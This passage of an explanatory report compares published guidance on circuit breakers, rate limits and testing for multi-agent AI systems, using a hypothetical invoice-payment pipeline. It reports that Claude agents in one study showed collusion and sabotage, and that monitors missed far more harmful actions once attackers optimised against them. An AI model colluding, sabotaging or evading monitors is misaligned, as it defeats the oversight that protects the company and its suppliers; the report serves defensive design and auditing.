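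A single planted fault can't reproduce failures that arise only from how agents interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude agents showed coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, and warns that small quirks in individual agents may combine into larger problems. Long runs with no planted fault are a better way to look for such interaction failures.

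Fixed attacks are probably the most misleading part of security tests. Le Fil IA's *Une étude met en doute la fiabilité des tests* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study in which a monitor missed fewer than 1% of harmful actions in standard attacks but more than a fifth after attackers optimised against it. The rule of three can't account for this because it assumes the next fault comes from the same source as the tested ones, whereas an attacker chooses the next one after seeing what failed.

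The company should therefore give a separate team the checker's rules and a few hundred attempts to get a forged invoice past it, and let the team revise the invoice after each rejection. The company will learn more from the number of attempts before the first success than from another thousand runs of an attack the checker already stops.

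## What published guidance specifies and leaves open

A company that has tested its controls may still have to convince a customer, an insurer or an auditor that they are good enough. It can point to published guidance, but this means little unless the guidance is specific enough for a company to fail it. Six questions help to judge that for any control that stops or slows agents:

1. What signal makes the control act?
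2. At what threshold does it act?
3. What does it stop?
4. What has to happen before work resumes?
5. How should the company test it?
6. Does the guidance cite evidence that the control works for agents?

The table applies these questions to three documents: OWASP's list of agent risks (2025), the guidance by six cyber agencies that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published, and the report by Reid and colleagues. The table covers only one of the ten guidelines in OWASP's entry on cascading failures (ASI08), the one on rate limiting and monitoring.

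| | OWASP's rate-limiting guideline | Six agencies | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and status | December 2025, voluntary industry list | May 2026, voluntary government guidance | August 2026, research for a government department |
| Signal | Fast-spreading commands, other anomalies | Unexpected behaviour, or a departure from rules or a normal baseline | Malformed or implausible outputs; in shared markets, many agents acting alike |
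| Threshold | None | None | Choice of controls left to each organisation |
| Scope | Not stated | An agent's permissions, or a separate group of agents | Depends on who governs the agents |
| Restart | Not stated | Return to a known-good version, with no conditions for resuming | Return to a last-known-good state |
| Test | Not stated | Chaos testing or red teaming, with no pass mark | Includes planted errors for human reviewers |
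| Evidence | None cited | None cited | Studies for some controls |

### OWASP's entry on cascading failures

OWASP says that more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list, and describes it as peer-reviewed. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* applies ASI08 to a small chat program for personal health data and quotes several of the ASI08 guidelines. One recommends sandboxes, least privilege and network segmentation, and another recommends a policy engine outside the agent, so that a corrupted plan can't directly cause a harmful action. The guideline on rate limiting is a single sentence: "Detect fast-spreading commands and throttle or pause on anomalies."

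SC Media reports that OWASP also lists symptoms of a cascade, including rapid propagation, spread between customers of a shared service, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions. A company could use these symptoms to trigger a circuit breaker, but it would have to decide how fast propagation must be to trip it. None of the three would reliably reveal a wrong account number in the invoice pipeline.

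*OWASP ASI08*, a page by PointGuard AI, which sells such controls, recommends circuit breakers between the agent that plans an action and the agent that carries it out. The closest equivalent in the invoice pipeline is the handoff from the Approver to the Payer. That is a sensible place for a breaker, but the location doesn't determine what the breaker should count.

The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues names real incidents for some of the other risks, such as an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, but none for cascading failures. The slide presentation *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates cascading failures with agents that defend a computer network. One agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and the others act on that error by shutting down or isolating parts of the network. NIST, the US standards agency, hosts the slides, but they are not NIST guidance.

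In this example, the automatic containment causes the damage, so a guideline to pause on anomalies could make such a failure worse unless it also limits how much one alert can stop and for how long. The slides do recommend that companies regularly red-team for cascades, by having their own testers attack the system to find weaknesses.

### The six agencies' guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend "trigger-action protocols", which automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is the closest recommendation to a circuit breaker, but it appears under the management of third-party components, where an engineer looking for circuit breakers might miss it. Restricting permissions suits a hijacked agent better than cutting one connection does. However, the guidance doesn't define unexpected behaviour or specify which permissions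 the agent should lose and who may restore them.

The agencies also recommend monitoring that compares agents' behaviour with fixed rules or with what is normal for them, and triggers "alerts or pauses". An alert doesn't stop an agent, but a company whose alerts go unread, as Knight Capital's emails did, could still say that it follows this recommendation.

The agencies advise giving agents fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms that limit the blast radius of unexpected behaviour, and running high-risk agents in separate domains. They don't suggest how a company should decide what blast radius is acceptable.

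The guidance recommends testing with simulations "such as multi-agent red teaming or chaos testing", so a company could do either one. It doesn't specify which faults to plant, how many runs to make or what result counts as a pass. It also recommends regularly checking whether agents can get around monitors, filters and approval steps, and rehearsing the response to a compromised agent.

The agencies say they can't be more exact because existing security tests for agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly capture real working conditions. They warn that the resulting gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". That is too pessimistic for simple controls, since a company can readily check whether ordinary software refuses a payment, but it is fairer for tests that depend on how a model will behave.

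The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice would affect the invoice company more than any threshold. The invoice pipeline pays out $2 million a day, so a strict reader would conclude that the company shouldn't run it at all.

Yet the same document explains how to control high-stakes actions by requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. Perhaps the agencies mean that agents may prepare such actions but not carry them out alone. Under that reading, a person would have to approve any payment the invoice company considers high-stakes.

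When the stakes are moderate, the agencies accept approval by several agents with no person involved. They don't require those agents to use different models, so three copies of the Approver could satisfy the recommendation and all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues, by contrast, recommend checking which agents share a model, training data or prompts, especially when one model evaluates another's work.

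### A menu of controls from Reid and colleagues

The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared this report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report doesn't commit the government to any action. Reid and colleagues say explicitly that they don't prescribe specific controls. They offer a selection for each type of failure, and the organisation chooses from it. A company can use the report to design its controls, but can't claim to comply with it.

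An auditor can still use its four categories to look for gaps:

- Prevention controls act before a failure, as a schema does at a handoff.
- Recovery controls detect a failure and limit the damage, as a circuit breaker does.
- Foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, support the others.
- Assurance activities check that the other controls work.

A company with a breaker and no test of it, for example, has a recovery control but no assurance.

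The report also warns against defining a system too narrowly. Suppose one of the invoice company's suppliers starts using an agent to write invoices and answer questions about them. The system now includes an agent the company doesn't govern, so an audit of only its own five agents would miss some of the ways a fault could enter or spread.

Reid and colleagues cite more evidence than the other two documents, but some of it is weaker than their summary suggests. They rank fixed handoff formats among the most effective ways to prevent cascades, based partly on Barrak's experiments, but part of the largest gain in those experiments appeared before any handoff. They also write that later agents in that study corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, but the fraction varied widely depending on which models were used.

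### Requirements that an auditor could check

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call the relevant standards immature. For further reading, they point to the baseline AI security requirements from ETSI, a European standards body, and to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Work to connect such documents is under way. Sotiropoulos wrote a UK government guide that is now part of ETSI's work, and lists AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, among the standards that OWASP may map its list to next.

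Mapping one document to another shows where they cover the same risk, but not whether a company's control works. Microsoft's *owasp llm top10 mapping* compares one of the company's toolkits with OWASP's separate list for language-model applications. The toolkit has limits on tokens, calls and time, as well as circuit breakers, to address the risk that somebody overloads the model. Microsoft rates this coverage as partial because the token budget is only advisory and the rate limiter isn't connected to anything.

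A less candid supplier could list the rate limiter as a feature without disclosing that it does nothing. Knight's $2 million limit also did nothing. An auditor should therefore ask to see a limit block something, because a feature list or policy document can't show that the limit works.

Some of the agencies' recommendations are specific enough to check in this way already:

- Agents can't write to their own logs.
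- The system refuses any agent or key that is missing from a trusted register.
- Agents can't change their own permissions.
- Every delegation to another agent has an expiry time and leaves a record.

An auditor can test whether a system rejects unregistered keys by trying to connect with one. Isolation boundaries are easier to check than circuit breakers and rate limits because the answer is yes or no. A circuit breaker may work as designed yet have a threshold so high that it never opens.

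A yes-or-no answer is also not enough when checking whether an agent has stopped. An auditor could already use Abak's distinction between receiving a stop, applying it and observing its effect, although this is one person's proposal, not an agreed standard.

### Whether guidance should set thresholds

General guidance can reasonably leave out numbers. Reid and colleagues point out that risk depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, so the same failure can justify different controls in different organisations. A limit of five payments an hour to new accounts suits an invoice company that normally makes one an hour. A payroll company that pays 15 new employees an hour would reach that limit in 20 minutes. The same limit would be far too loose for a company that pays $1 million per invoice.

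Fixed numbers also become outdated, as the thresholds for the first US trading halts did. A published cap on tokens or steps could become outdated sooner, because newer models may need far more or far fewer for the same task. Publishing a fraud threshold would also let attackers deliberately stay below it.

A small project may not need every control. Velida considers a fixed set of tools and an external limit of 100 calls a minute enough for a program with one user, but thinks an independent policy engine would be critical in a system where agents can call other agents. Both judgements are reasonable, and a single rule for both systems would probably be too strict for the first or too weak for the second.

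Companies with very different safeguards can then claim to follow the same advice. For example, two companies with identical invoice pipelines might both monitor for anomalies and pause their agents. One opens its breaker when five of the last 50 messages have raised an alarm, while the other requires 25 because it copied the 50% default from Netflix's library.

If a faulty update makes the Extractor misread one invoice in five, the first breaker limits the damage to about $10,000, as calculated earlier. The second breaker has less than a one-in-a-million chance of opening in any window of 50 messages, so it will almost certainly stay closed all day while the Extractor misreads $400,000 of invoices.

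Software defaults for when a breaker opens also differ, so they can't settle the question. The Microsoft library that Velida uses opens its breaker by default when 10% of requests fail within 30 seconds. On a busy service where 30% of requests fail, that breaker would open but Netflix's would not.

A better approach is to require a method and let each company calculate its own threshold. The company would state the largest loss it can bear, derive the threshold from that loss and the time staff need to respond, and test it with planted faults. The SEC's rule on pre-trade checks, which lets brokers choose their own financial limits, is a precedent.

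This approach shifts some of the discretion to choosing a tolerable loss. A careless company could declare that it can bear a $5 million loss and set its limits to match. That may be acceptable if only its owners would lose money. If the loss would fall on customers or patients, a regulator or a contract should set the maximum. A full calculation would be excessive for a hobby project, so guidance could require one only when the possible loss exceeds a set amount.

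Common thresholds make more sense when many companies have to stop together, as on stock exchanges and perhaps in a marketplace for agents.

Guidance could also set numbers for tests, because the statistics don't depend on the business. The rule of three applies whether agents handle invoices or hospital appointments. A standard could require companies to report their number of runs and escapes, even if each company chose its own target.

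### A clause for the invoice pipeline

The invoice company could turn its limit of $10,000 an hour on payments to new accounts into this requirement:

> Software outside the agents must refuse any payment that would bring the total sent to new accounts above $10,000 within 60 minutes. An account is new for a supplier until 30 days after the company first used it to pay them. After a refusal, all payments to new accounts must stop until an employee who did not enter the account details has confirmed them with each affected supplier. Before launch, and after any change to the models, prompts, permissions or payment software, the company must try to exceed the limit in a test system and keep a record showing that every attempt failed. It must also replay a month of genuine payments and record how many the limit would block.

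The signal is the amount sent to new accounts, and the threshold follows from the company's tolerable loss of $50,000 and its three-hour detection time. Only payments to new accounts stop, so the rest of the pipeline keeps working. These payments resume once somebody has confirmed the accounts, rather than after a fixed time, because waiting would not correct a wrong account number.

Under this clause, a courier's account is still new for a supplier even if the company has already paid the courier through it. The limit therefore applies if a fault sends the supplier's money to the courier. It would not apply if an account stopped being new once the company had paid anyone through it.

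The test replays genuine payments because a company could otherwise pass by refusing every payment. The clause sets no maximum on how many payments the limit may delay, since the company bears the cost of delays. If late payments would seriously harm suppliers, the clause should include a maximum.

An auditor could check the requirement in three ways. The first is to calculate the highest 60-minute total to new accounts from the bank's own records, which the agents can't edit. The second is to send six payments of $2,000 each to a dummy account in the test system, where the sixth should fail. The auditor should repeat this test with all six arriving at once, in case the software checks each payment before it has counted the others. The auditor should also repeat it with the payment history unavailable, when the software should refuse all six. The third is to list every credential the bank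 accepts and confirm that no agent holds one, because an agent with a credential could bypass the limit.

The payment software always gives the same answer for the same input, so the test needs varied cases more than thousands of repeats. A model-based checker would need a different clause, such as one that requires it to catch all of 3,000 different invoices with planted errors and limits how many good invoices it may wrongly hold. The company would also need separate clauses for wrong amounts and runaway model calls, which this one doesn't cover.
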